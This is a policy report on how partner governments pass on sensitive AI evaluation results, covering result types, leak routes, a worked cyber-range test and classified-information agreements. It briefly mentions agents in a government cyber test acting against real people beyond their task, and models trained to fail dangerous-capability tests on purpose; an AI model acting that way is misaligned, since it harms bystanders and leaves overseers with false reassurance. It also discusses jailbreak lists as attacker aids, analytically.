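# Onward Sharing of Sensitive AI Evaluation Results by Foreign Government Partners

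## What do governments learn from testing AI models, and whom do they tell?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. Since late 2023, a handful of governments have set up public bodies to test these models for abilities that could do serious harm, such as helping with a biological weapon or an attack on a computer network. These bodies share their findings with other parts of their own government, and some also share them with other governments. Onward transfer happens when a recipient passes the information to anyone the sender did not agree to, such as another agency, a company or a third country. Governments have decades of experience with this problem in intelligence, nuclear secrets and software vulnerabilities, but about three years with AI test results, and little of that recent experience is public.

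### What a government evaluation is

A public benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that anyone can run on a released model, so that people can compare scores. A government evaluation may include benchmarks, but it starts from a particular way someone could use a model to cause harm. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, describes its method. Staff first work out how a given person, perhaps someone with no relevant training, might use a model to cause damage, and then build tests around that path. This often requires highly sensitive information about threat actors and methods of attack, which the designers of a public benchmark would rarely have.

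Testing runs in tiers. The first, automated question sets and tasks, takes a few days. If the results are worrying, specialists spend a week or two probing the model by hand. The deepest tier takes several weeks and can include trials that compare people using the model with people using ordinary tools such as internet search. To test cyber skills, AISI makes heavy use of "capture the flag" tasks, in which the model, running as an agent with software tools, must find an item hidden in a target computer system.

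AISI does much of this testing before a model's release, when the developer's competitors do not yet know what the model can do. It also asks for a "helpful only" version, without the usual training to refuse dangerous requests, and for the ability to switch off the safeguards around the product. Testing the finished product shows what an ordinary user will get, but reveals much less about what a determined attacker could obtain after breaking the safeguards. Results from tests without safeguards therefore describe a model that the public has never used, which is a large part of why anyone would want to keep them secret.

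### Six kinds of evaluation result

An evaluation result is anything a test of an AI model produces. That covers material of very different sensitivity, and a promise to "share results" means little until somebody says which of these it includes:

1. Headline scores reduce a test to a figure or a comparison. The AI Security Institute has published one on cyber skills: the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which anyone can download, perform about as well as closed frontier models that came out four to seven months before them.

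2. Full transcripts record what the model wrote and did during a test, step by step. Members of the international network of testing bodies recommend transcript analysis as a check on whether a score is sound, according to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. But a transcript of a successful capture-the-flag run is also a worked example of a break-in.

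3. Elicitation methods are the prompts, tools and settings that bring out the most a model can do. AISI's include careful prompt wording, extra training on a narrow set of tasks, ways round the safeguards, and "scaffolding", which is software that lets the model browse the internet, manage files or work through a problem in repeated passes. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, give these techniques as an example of what an institute might prefer to withhold, since a recipient could use them to build more powerful systems.

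4. Weaknesses in safeguards are the specific attacks that get a model to comply with a request it should refuse. AISI can pass these to the developer, who can then fix them. Canada's institute has argued for maximum transparency in evaluation but makes an exception here: it would hold back insights into such attacks, along with test questions on cyber and on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear hazards, as the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) recounts.

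5. Software flaws are faults that the model finds in other people's programs. When AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos in April 2026, the model proved able to exploit security weaknesses, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). In October governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models uncovered critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* did not trace that discovery to a government test, but a government test could produce one like it.

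6. Confidential facts from the developer reach the tester along with the model. AISI asks for discussions with the company's own technical staff about the model's capabilities, its planned safeguards and the results of internal tests. Private evaluators sometimes see more. The four outside firms named in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* can receive source code, training data and checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model from different stages of its training.

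A single report can easily mix several of these. A write-up of a cyber test might include a score, extracts from transcripts, a description of the scaffolding, something the developer said in confidence and something an intelligence agency knows about who would use such a tool. The originator of a piece of information is the government or company it first came from, whose consent is needed to pass it on. This write-up has at least two originators, possibly three, and AISI cannot consent on behalf of the others. The developer does not automatically see everything either. AISI wants guarantees that developers will not log its tests, and it tries to tell them enough to trust a finding without revealing its full method.

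### Who holds the results, and by what right

AISI opened in November 2023. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. It works through voluntary agreements with the big developers, nearly all of them American. In September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them, and AISI regained access after 17 days.

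AISI's American counterpart, which also depends on consent, is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department division that succeeded the US AI Safety Institute. It recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

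A presidential order of June 2026 added a more secretive American testing route, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes. National security agencies draw up a classified benchmark for cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross its threshold. The government then asks participating developers to give it access to those models for up to 30 days before their first release to selected partners. This is also voluntary. The White House finalised the testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). For foreign partners, this means that some American results now originate in an intelligence agency and are likely to be classified from the start.

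The EU AI Office is the clear exception in its legal powers. It is part of the European Commission, which can in certain circumstances evaluate a general-purpose model itself under the EU's AI Act of 2024. The Commission can also, in certain circumstances, require access to the model, including its source code, and fine a provider that refuses.

The sensible working assumption is that the institutes of Japan, Korea, Singapore and Canada test models only with the developers' consent. Adan and colleagues treat voluntary agreements as the usual way for such institutes to get models, and allow that only some institutes may have models to test. The work that the Singaporean, Canadian and French institutes have published with AISI is guidance on how to test and report. Australia's institute was still being set up in May 2026.

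Whether testing is compulsory or voluntary also affects sharing. Adan and colleagues expect companies to be less willing to sign a voluntary agreement if they know the results will be passed on. An institute that depends on consent therefore has a reason to be careful about where results go, because it could lose access to the next model if a partner is careless with them. The AI Office faces less of this risk, though even a regulator gets more from a company that cooperates.

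Most of these bodies meet through a network founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten founding members were the US, the UK, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Kenya, France and the European Union. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The membership had not changed by July 2026.

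Membership in the Network does not give a government clearance to see other members' secrets. Shortly before its first meeting, Adan and colleagues thought the Network was better described as a gathering of separate entities than as an entity itself. Its members have run joint tests and agreed on much about method, but after talks in San Diego in late 2025 they still listed what evaluators should and should not share as an open question. Only four of the ten members (Australia, Canada, the UK and the US) also belong to the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing partnership whose fifth member is New Zealand. Adan and colleagues suggest that methods for testing national security risks might best be shared only among institutes whose countries already share intelligence.

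### The path of one result

Suppose a developer gives AISI a helpful-only copy of an unreleased model, and AISI finds that the model can break into a type of control system that power companies use. Most of the channels this finding would pass through are real.

AISI strictly controls a developer's information internally. Staff work in groups whose members are listed by name, see only what they need, and use separate code names for the company and the testing exercise. At this stage the developer knows, at least in principle, who holds its information.

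The finding does no good, however, if it stays with the institute. Somebody has to warn the power companies, and that means telling the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency, and probably ministers. The developer dealt with only one institute, so it will learn which other officials have read the report only if someone tells it. Information can also reach the top of government quickly. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee about a letter in which AISI had briefed him on the growing risks from AI, and he asked the institute to publish it, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. AISI wrote and published the letter itself, so this was not onward transfer, but a confidential briefing became public in very little time. Reporting lines are less clear in Washington. Two unnamed former officials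 told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which may leave no record of who received what.

The UK then shares its results abroad. DSIT (2026), the UK's science and technology department, says that AISI shares best practice through the Network and through bilateral partnerships. The bilateral partnerships can cover more than best practice. Years earlier, Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, said the UK would share information about its testing "and the results" with Canada, but declined to tell The Logic, a Canadian news outlet, which models AISI was testing. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) goes further, providing for Five Eyes channels "for sensitive reporting".

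Before sending the report, AISI would attach a caveat, a written restriction on who may see the information and for what purpose. The caveat might limit the power-system finding to the partner's testing institute and cyber agency, for defensive use, and bar its release to companies. Once the report is sent, AISI cannot check whether the partner follows the caveat, so it must rely on the partner's assurances and whatever else the partner chooses to tell it.

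A report sent to a partner government is unlikely to stay within one office. Under the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, for instance, AISI deals with AI Norway, while the two countries' security agencies, the NCSC and Norway's NSM, handle cyber matters. Contractors and advisers may also see the report. AISI has outside advisers review its own test designs, and a partner that did the same would be showing the material to people outside government. The Federation of American Scientists wants the US to have government-contracted research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess its evaluation standards. The partner's own rules could permit all of these readers even if the sender never agreed to them.

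Onward sharing can also result from two ordinary agreements. The UK and Australia aim to share information on AI capabilities and risks, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). The Australian Government says it has a separate memorandum with Canada on exchanging information about methods, tools and evaluations. Together, these agreements could allow information to pass from the UK to Canada through Australia. That is probably harmless among these three Five Eyes countries, but it would not be if the final recipient were a less trusted country. By then, an analyst may also have rewritten the finding for a national assessment, leaving out the caveat and any sign that the information came from AISI, or from a developer before that. Neither AISI nor the developer would be able to recognise it.

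### Sharing a model and sharing results

Most of the public argument in 2026 was about letting other testers run models, rather than telling others what the tests found. The White House wanted American models to be secure before partners such as the UK received them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

If a government tests a model through the developer's own servers, the developer can cut off access at any time, but nobody can recall a report that another government has read. A tester with access to the model can ask it new questions, whereas a report contains only what its writers included. A government without access to a model can still learn about it from a partner's results, which Adan and colleagues count among the benefits of sharing.

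Some sharing falls between passing on a test score and passing on a model. AISI has warned that evaluators' work might produce systems more dangerous than the ones they received. A test team may have done this if it has given a model extra training and built scaffolding around it. Giving that scaffolding to a recipient to use with a model they already have is closer to sharing a model than to sharing a score.

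### Will and ability

A partner will honor a caveat only if it is willing and able to. Adan and colleagues raise willingness and ability as separate worries about enlarging the Network, because some countries see each other as rivals and some have weaker cybersecurity. A rival with excellent security may decide that its own companies or spies need the information more than it needs the sender's trust. A friendly government with poor security may intend to keep its promise but lose the file to a hacker.

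Even a close ally's ability to protect sensitive results can be in doubt. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the best-funded body of its kind, yet in August 2026 it reported that AI agents in one of its own cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people, well outside their task. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened the agents' internet access and added live monitoring, with help from the NCSC, before resuming most of its work around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). In November, a cyberattack forced services at the UK's work and pensions ministry offline, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Neither account mentions the loss of any evaluation results, but an American official deciding what to send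 to London would be right to ask about both incidents.

The example does, however, give reason to doubt an ally's will to honour a caveat. The White House's request in September broke no caveat, since it concerned models and not a British secret, but it showed how quickly an ally's policy can change. The reports about CAISI raise a narrower problem. If AISI had sent a result for CAISI's eyes only, and CAISI's staff were also reporting informally to the White House, they might find it hard to refuse a request for the result even if they had no wish to break the caveat.

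A partner is uncertain if the sender cannot establish that it is willing and able to honor a caveat. This includes many friendly governments, because a sender can rarely inspect an ally's networks or predict its next administration. Whether a partner is uncertain also depends on what is being sent. AISI's comparison of open and closed models, for example, is on its website, so sharing it requires no trust.

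## What can go wrong once a partner has the results?

The harm from a leak depends mostly on which of the six kinds of result leaked and who obtained it. A published score is very unlikely to hurt anyone, but a description of an unfixed software flaw could let an attacker into thousands of computers.

### What an unintended holder could do

Results that reveal software flaws are the most urgent concern. Until the maker of a program has fixed a flaw and its users have installed the fix, anyone who knows about it can try to break in. Models now find such flaws cheaply. AISI describes a weakness in a cloud system that let an ordinary user reach other users' work and data. One frontier model found the five-step attack for under £150 in usage fees. AISI's engineers could follow the attack once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. Someone who stole the write-up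 would have the attack without needing the skill to find it.

Anyone who has the results needs only an ordinary account with the developer to exploit a weakness in a model's safeguards. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, says its model GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around safeguards, compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Sharing that percentage is harmless, but a list of the 8.5% of requests that the model did not refuse would give an attacker a good starting point. The attacker would still face OpenAI's other defences, which include monitoring accounts and setting stricter limits for users it considers risky.

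A foreign laboratory that obtained a set of elicitation methods could copy a line of research. It would learn which tools and settings are worth using without paying for the experiments that led nowhere. Leaked methods could also make existing open-weight models more dangerous. When AISI tested two of these models in 2026, it made no special effort to bring out their best performance, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says the tests probably underestimated them slightly for that reason. Someone with better methods could get more out of the same models, which are free to download and which no developer could withdraw.

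Full transcripts carry the same risk as software flaws if they record a working attack. They can also ruin the test, because a model trained on them will do well on it whatever its general ability. If the test measures dangerous abilities, a developer may prefer a low score and could train the model to recognise the tasks and fail them. The government would then be falsely reassured about the model. A test could also be ruined without any bad intent if a transcript reached the open web and a developer collected it with other training data, and the institute might go on using the test for years without knowing.

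The commercial value lies mostly in a developer's confidential information. A partner government that wants to support a national AI company might be tempted to tell that company what a rival is building, how the rival plans to protect it and where it is weak. Even a headline score has commercial value if it arrives early enough. AISI tested a pre-release copy of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, and OpenAI launched the model around the middle of that month. Anyone who saw the scores on 13 November would have known about the model before OpenAI's customers did.

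Headline scores can also embarrass a government. If AISI found that a model could break into the kind of network most British ministries use, and a partner accidentally revealed this before the ministries had responded, ministers would face questions about why they had kept quiet, and attackers would know which networks to target. Leaking an unpublished test that makes an ally's favourite AI company look bad could cause a diplomatic row even if the results were of no use to criminals.

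### How results get out

A partner may decide to pass a result on. It might trade the result to a third government, or give it to a domestic company to help it catch up with the leading American companies. It might also have a decent motive, such as warning a neighbour whose power grid runs on the same equipment. The sender loses control of the result in each case, though the harm is very different.

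A partner can use results for a new purpose without passing them to another organisation. A cyber agency that receives details of a flaw so it can defend power companies may also employ people who break into foreign networks, and they could use the flaw too. A regulator might receive a result for scientific comparison and then rely on it in a case against the developer. The sender is very unlikely to notice either, because the information stays within the organisation that received it.

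Insiders leak for money, out of resentment, under pressure from a foreign intelligence service, or because they think it is right. An official who reads that a new model can disable a power network may believe that the public should know, and may give a journalist more detail than the public needs. Knowledge also spreads when people change jobs. An evaluator who moves from a government institute to an AI company takes along a good deal of knowledge about elicitation, and there will be no computer record of the transfer.

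Hackers are targeting the governments that exchange these results. The UK's work and pensions ministry, the Canadian government and the European Commission have all recently faced AI-assisted cyberattacks, according to The Jakarta Post, which does not mention any loss of test results. Developers have started to worry about where their models are tested, and OpenAI plans to give outside testers recommended security controls for higher-risk evaluations. Those controls would cover the tester's own systems, but not a copy of the findings on a foreign ministry's server.

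A court or a domestic law can also force a partner to disclose a result it wanted to protect. A company that loses a public contract over a bad test result may sue and demand to see the evidence. A journalist may file a freedom-of-information request, or a parliamentary committee may summon the officials who read the report. The partner's officials may then have to choose between the confidentiality they promised a foreign government and their duty at home.

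Finally, governments and alliances change. New ministers inherit the results but may feel much less bound by their predecessors' promises. If relations worsen, the sender can stop sharing new results but cannot take back those it has already sent. Most of these routes have precedents in older kinds of security sharing, and they often combine. For example, a well-meant transfer to another agency also gives hackers another network to target.

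### The Zero Energy test

On 1 December 2026 AISI published the results of its hardest cyber test so far. The test is a good worked example because so much about it is public. It is a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model can attack without hurting anyone. In an earlier range, The Last Ones, AISI had placed weaknesses for the model to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the newer range, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted way in.

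Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the American security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the security design. The network has separate zones for office work, system management and research. Its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic, software that watches each machine for attacks and a dedicated computer for the most powerful administrator accounts, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Each model began with a connection to the network but no login details. AISI told it to gain administrative control of the research zone and gave it no further guidance.

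GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Most headlines used that figure, but the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

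Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the result surprised AISI, which had spent five months on the range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. AISI was also struck that the two models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to check them and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier ranges.

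Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and no human or AI was actively defending the network. One of Windows' built-in protections for login details was off because it worked badly in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was also small and entirely on-premises, whereas most organisations now rely on cloud services.

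The most awkward caveat is that a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services from the start, so they never had to break through the company's outer machines. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes AISI's description of this as starting from "assumed compromise". The test therefore provides a lot of evidence about what these models can do inside a network, but less about whether they can get into one. AISI plans to fix the error and test both starting points in the next version.

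Other limits mean that results may understate what a model can do. AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", since better scaffolding, a larger budget or a human helper could improve on them. GPT-5.6 Sol might also have succeeded with more time or a different set-up, according to Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026).

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, or that it can evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks on their own. Infosecurity Magazine reports that he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. I think the main finding still holds for organisations whose networks nobody monitors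 overnight.

### What a full log would add

An attacker who reads the public account learns that such a break-in is possible, roughly what it costs and which models can do it. They also learn that the models drew on cryptography, operating system internals and network protocol analysis. This encourages an attacker but gives them little to work from. Defenders gain more from publication because the NCSC released advice alongside the results. It advised them to cut unnecessary internet exposure, fix flaws within hours, and treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

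The full logs, by contrast, would record 23 successful attacks step by step, including the experiments that failed and the tools the models built. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* relays a second-hand account that the NCSC's reviewers had looked over the design and found no complete route to the goal. If so, the logs contain routes that specialists had missed.

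Some of that would be useless elsewhere, because any step that relied on the router mistake works only in AISI's simulation, and updates may since have fixed some of the other weaknesses. A thief would have to separate the general techniques from the flaws specific to the simulation. Those techniques and the home-made tools are the most likely to work against a real company, since the simulated network ran real Windows systems.

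The value of the logs also depends on who holds them. Someone with a copy of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards could produce a new log for about $168 and would gain little by stealing one, but hardly anyone outside OpenAI and its authorised testers has such a copy. A criminal group or foreign service without such a model would gain much more, as would a developer looking for training material. AISI intends to run Zero Energy on other companies' models, and if a developer had trained its model on the logs, the results for that model would be worthless.

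### How fast the risk of a leak adds up

Nobody has published a leak rate for evaluation results, so the numbers that follow are illustrative. Suppose a sender gives the same result to *n* recipients, each of which has a chance *p* of leaking it within a year. A leak here means that the result reaches the public or somebody hostile. Each recipient keeps the secret with a chance of 1−*p*. If the recipients fail independently of one another, all of them keep it with a chance of (1−*p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one leak is:

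1 − (1−*p*)^*n*

Sharing results with many partners can create a substantial risk of a leak even if each partner looks very safe. If ten partners each have an independent 2% chance of leaking the results, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98^10, or 18.3%.

Now suppose that each recipient also has a 20% chance of passing the result to five more holders. Each of those holders has the same 2% chance of leaking it that year, and none passes it further. The chance that one recipient and its contacts all keep the result secret is 0.98 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.98^5), or about 96.1%. For ten recipients, the chance of at least one leak rises to 32.7%. The chance that at least one of the ten recipients passes the result on is 89.3%, so the sender should expect onward transfer even in a year without a leak.

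| Illustrative assumptions | Chance of at least one leak in a year |
|---|---|
| Ten recipients at 2% each | 18.3% |
| The same, each with a 20% chance of supplying five more holders | 32.7% |
| Nine recipients at 2% and one at 20% | 33.3% |
| Ten recipients at 4% each | 33.5% |
| Ten recipients who keep their only copies on one shared system, with a 2% chance of a breach | 2.0% |

One careless partner raises the odds of a leak about as much as all the onward sharing does. A sender may therefore need to worry more about its least careful partner than about the average one.

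The independence assumption is doubtful. Partners buy the same software, hire the same contractors and face the same hackers, so one flaw could expose several of them together. But if each partner's own chance of a leak stays at 2%, failures that happen together leave more years in which nothing leaks, which is better when the first leak spoils the secret. The last row of the table shows the extreme case, where either every copy leaks or none does.

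In practice, though, a shared cause often raises every partner's chance of failure. The models under test may themselves be making the results harder to protect. A new model that breaks into ordinary government networks could double *p* for all ten partners at once, raising the chance that at least one fails from 18.3% to 33.5%. Haigh's judgement about British company networks makes this a reasonable worry.

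### How the harm fades

A software flaw loses most of its value to an attacker once users have installed the fix. That can take hours in a well-run company and years elsewhere. The NCSC tells organisations to replace or disconnect internet-facing systems they cannot patch or monitor, which suggests that many are still running. A flaw in old industrial equipment may stay dangerous long after its maker has published a fix.

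Weaknesses in safeguards can also stop being useful quickly if the developer knows about them. OpenAI checks GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing, so some of the jailbreaks on a stolen list may no longer work. Developers can't fix copies of open-weight models that people have already downloaded, but a leaked weakness matters less for these models because anyone with the weights can often remove the safeguards easily.

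Open-weight models also make it harder to keep findings about a model's abilities secret, because anyone can repeat the test once a downloadable model has the same ability. In July 2026, AISI found that open-weight models trailed the best models on cyber tasks by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The July range reflects two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model from nearly seven months earlier.

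GPT-6.2 Astra launched in mid-November 2026, so that gap would put a comparable open-weight model between mid-March and mid-June 2027. Haigh, who uses a slightly shorter gap of 4 to 6 months, expects open models comparable to Astra sometime in 2027. His looser date is safer, because AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026. In July, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, performed significantly below the newest frontier models. Kimi K3 was nonetheless ahead of GLM-5.2, according to The Decoder, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

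AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can act before others get the same abilities without safeguards. A leak leaves defenders with less of that time. It could even shorten the gap itself if a developer of open-weight models trained on the stolen logs.

The risk of a harmful leak also depends on how quickly a result's sensitivity fades. If ten partners each have the same 2% chance per year of leaking a result, the chance that at least one leaks it while it is still sensitive is about 9.6% if it stays sensitive for six months and 45.5% if it stays sensitive for three years. A sender therefore needs to know how long a result will stay sensitive as well as how much harm a leak would do.

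Results about biological or chemical weapons may stay sensitive for much longer than results about software. A software company can send out a fix overnight, but a new vaccine or treatment takes far longer, and some hazards have neither. The 4 to 7 month gap can't be relied on here, because AISI says that nobody can infer anything from it about other capabilities.

Elicitation methods can stay useful after the model they were developed on is replaced, because a good way of organising an agent's work may also suit the next model. Information about who is planning attacks, and how a government knows, can put a source at risk for many years. A developer's confidential facts vary more in how long they stay sensitive. A launch date is worthless after the launch, while a promising research direction may stay valuable until a rival finds it independently.

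Test questions can stay useful long after they are written. AISI uses 70 of its 96 short cyber tasks to compare new models with older ones, and a leak of those 70 would damage the whole series of comparisons. The hardest ranges may become outdated sooner. Models solved Zero Energy on its first use, and AISI now thinks models could overtake new ranges before it has finished building them.

### How much is already public

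One could object that this secrecy protects little. AISI published a technical report on Zero Energy as well as a summary. OpenAI publishes its refusal rates, and outside testers publish scores. For example, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security company Irregular, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of Irregular's hard challenges on one set of tests, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that neither model solved any in the top category. An attacker can learn from such pages which model to target and what kind of work it does well.

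The objection is mostly right for headline scores. A government that restricted a score already published on a developer's website would annoy its partners without protecting anyone. Secrecy also has a drawback when the information is new, because a partner that never hears about a weakness cannot defend against it.

But the public scores leave out what an attacker would most want. In Irregular's challenges, the model has to find previously unknown flaws in real software and hardware. The records behind the published 39% could identify several vulnerable products and a way into each. OpenAI's published 91.5% similarly omits the requests that got through, which are the sensitive part.

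The risk of a leak also depends on when a partner receives the results. AISI finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra on 13 November and published on 1 December. Even the headline result was secret for those 18 days, so a partner who received it early could have leaked valuable information.

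## What rules stop a government from passing on a partner's secrets?

Governments that share secrets rely mainly on originator control, the rule that a recipient may not pass on or reuse information without the originator's consent. It is also known as the third-party rule, and British ministers and judges call it the control principle. Two governments usually write it into a security agreement, promising to protect each other's classified information. Each country's criminal law punishes some people who leak. Very little holds the governments themselves to the promise except the threat that a partner will share less.

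### One secret, step by step

Suppose that the UK has classified AISI's finding about power companies' control systems and is thinking of sending it to Japan. (These rules apply only to classified information, which many AI results may not be.) Originator control then works roughly like this:

1. Marking. The official who writes the report gives it a classification, such as UK SECRET, according to the harm a leak would do. That fixes how readers must store and send it. The official can also attach a caveat limiting its readers and uses.

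2. The release decision. Somebody with the authority to do so decides whether Japan should have this particular report. The security agreement makes release possible but doesn't oblige the UK to send anything. If part of the report came from a developer or a third government, the UK needs their consent as well, and it may end up sending a shorter version.

3. Transfer. The report travels through a government channel to an office that can sign for it. Japan is then responsible for protecting it.

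4. A request to pass it on. A Japanese official wants to warn South Korea, which uses the same equipment, and must ask the UK in writing beforehand. A useful request names the reader, the passages and the reason.

5. Consent or refusal. The UK can agree, refuse, or offer a version that leaves out how the attack works. Japan needs written approval in advance, so no answer means no.

6. A breach. If the report gets out anyway, Japan must tell the UK, find out what happened and report back. The UK can then warn the developer and the power companies, and decide what to send Japan in future.

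The last step depends heavily on Japan's honesty, since the UK may have no other way to learn of a breach.

### Three agreements, clause by clause

The US and Japan signed the *Agreement Concerning Security Measures For The Protection Of Classified Military Information* (2007). The UK has equivalent agreements with Japan (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Agreement on the Security of Information*, 2013) and the EU (Council of the European Union, *Agreement concerning security procedures for exchanging and protecting classified information*, 2021). Much of the wording is standard, and Japan's agreement with Ukraine (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan) has almost the same third-party clause. But the first three agreements differ on several points that matter to a government sending information.

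| Clause | US–Japan, 2007 | UK–Japan, 2013 | EU–UK, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release to a third country | Only with the sender's prior written approval | The same | The same, case by case |
| Release to the recipient's contractors | Security checks, but no consent from the sender | The same | Only with the sender's prior written consent |
| Standard of protection | Substantially equivalent to the sender's | Equal to what the recipient gives its own secrets | Equivalent to what the recipient gives its own secrets |
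| Security visits | Recipient must permit them after consultation | Recipient may permit them | Both sides must make them, at times they agree |
| Demands from courts | No specific clause | Recipient notifies the sender | Recipient notifies the sender and takes its views into account |
| Disputes | No specific clause | Consultation only | Consultation |

The third-party clause in the US–Japan agreement covers "any government, person, firm, institution, organization, or other entity of a third country". It applies only to third countries, so it does not stop one Japanese ministry from giving an American secret to another. The officials who receive the secret need a security clearance and a work-related reason to see it, but Japan does not need US permission. The UK–Japan agreement works the same way, so if the UK wants its finding to stay inside one Japanese agency, it has to say so in a caveat.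 The EU's agreement with the UK is stricter, since the EU bodies it names need the UK's written consent before they share a British secret with other EU bodies.

The agreements also differ over whose consent counts. The agreement among EU member states, reproduced in the Irish Treaty Series (2015), requires the originator's consent before anyone lowers a classification. Under the US–Japan agreement, Japan needs approval only from the government that sent the information. If an American report contains a company's confidential information, the company has no rights against Japan and must rely on the US government to protect its interests.

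All three agreements let the recipient use the information only for the purpose for which the sender provided it. If that purpose was clear, this would stop a cyber agency from using a flaw it received for defence to attack someone. But none of the agreements requires the sender to state the purpose in writing, and a recipient who gets a report "for information" can argue that almost any official use is allowed.

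Governments that share secrets need to match their classification levels because countries divide their secrets differently. American Secret, for example, corresponds to Japan's *Gokuhi*. After the UK dropped two of its lower levels, it had to amend its agreement with Japan through the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Protocol amending the Agreement on the Security of information* (2015), which took effect on 1 April 2015. Japan's lowest level, *Hi*, no longer had a British counterpart, so the UK Government agreed to protect *Hi* information as if it were UK SECRET. It protects EU CONFIDENTIAL information the same way.

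Governments with matching labels may still protect secrets unequally. Under the US–Japan agreement, Japan must come close to the American standard. Under the other two agreements, the recipient only has to treat foreign secrets as well as its own, so a government that is careless with its own secrets could be equally careless with its partner's and still comply. The EU and the UK reduce this risk by having their security authorities agree, before any exchange, that the recipient can protect the information.

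The visits are a further, modest check. American security officials can go to Japan to watch how its officials handle secrets, at places both sides have agreed on, but they cannot arrive unannounced and search a ministry's computers. Records help somewhat more. Under the UK–Japan agreement, the recipient keeps a log of the classified information it receives electronically and shows it to the sender on request. This log is the start of a chain of custody (a record of who has held the information, when and in what form), but it records only that a report arrived, not who has read it since.

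Copies and translations must carry the original's markings or their equivalent. The UK–Japan agreement applies the same rule to anything new that a contractor writes using the information, but has no equally explicit clause for an official's summary. The agreement still protects the information in such a summary, because it covers information in any form, but a later reader may have no way of knowing that if the summary is unmarked.

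A recipient must report a loss immediately, even if it only suspects one, and then investigate. This works well enough for a stolen laptop, but less well when a government deliberately passes the information on, because that government would have to report itself.

The two agreements with Japan renew automatically each year unless either side gives ninety days' notice to end them, and the EU–UK agreement ends if the wider trade agreement does. In all three, the duty to protect information already sent continues indefinitely after the agreement ends. None of them requires the recipient to return everything, so the sender must rely on a government that may have just withdrawn from the agreement.

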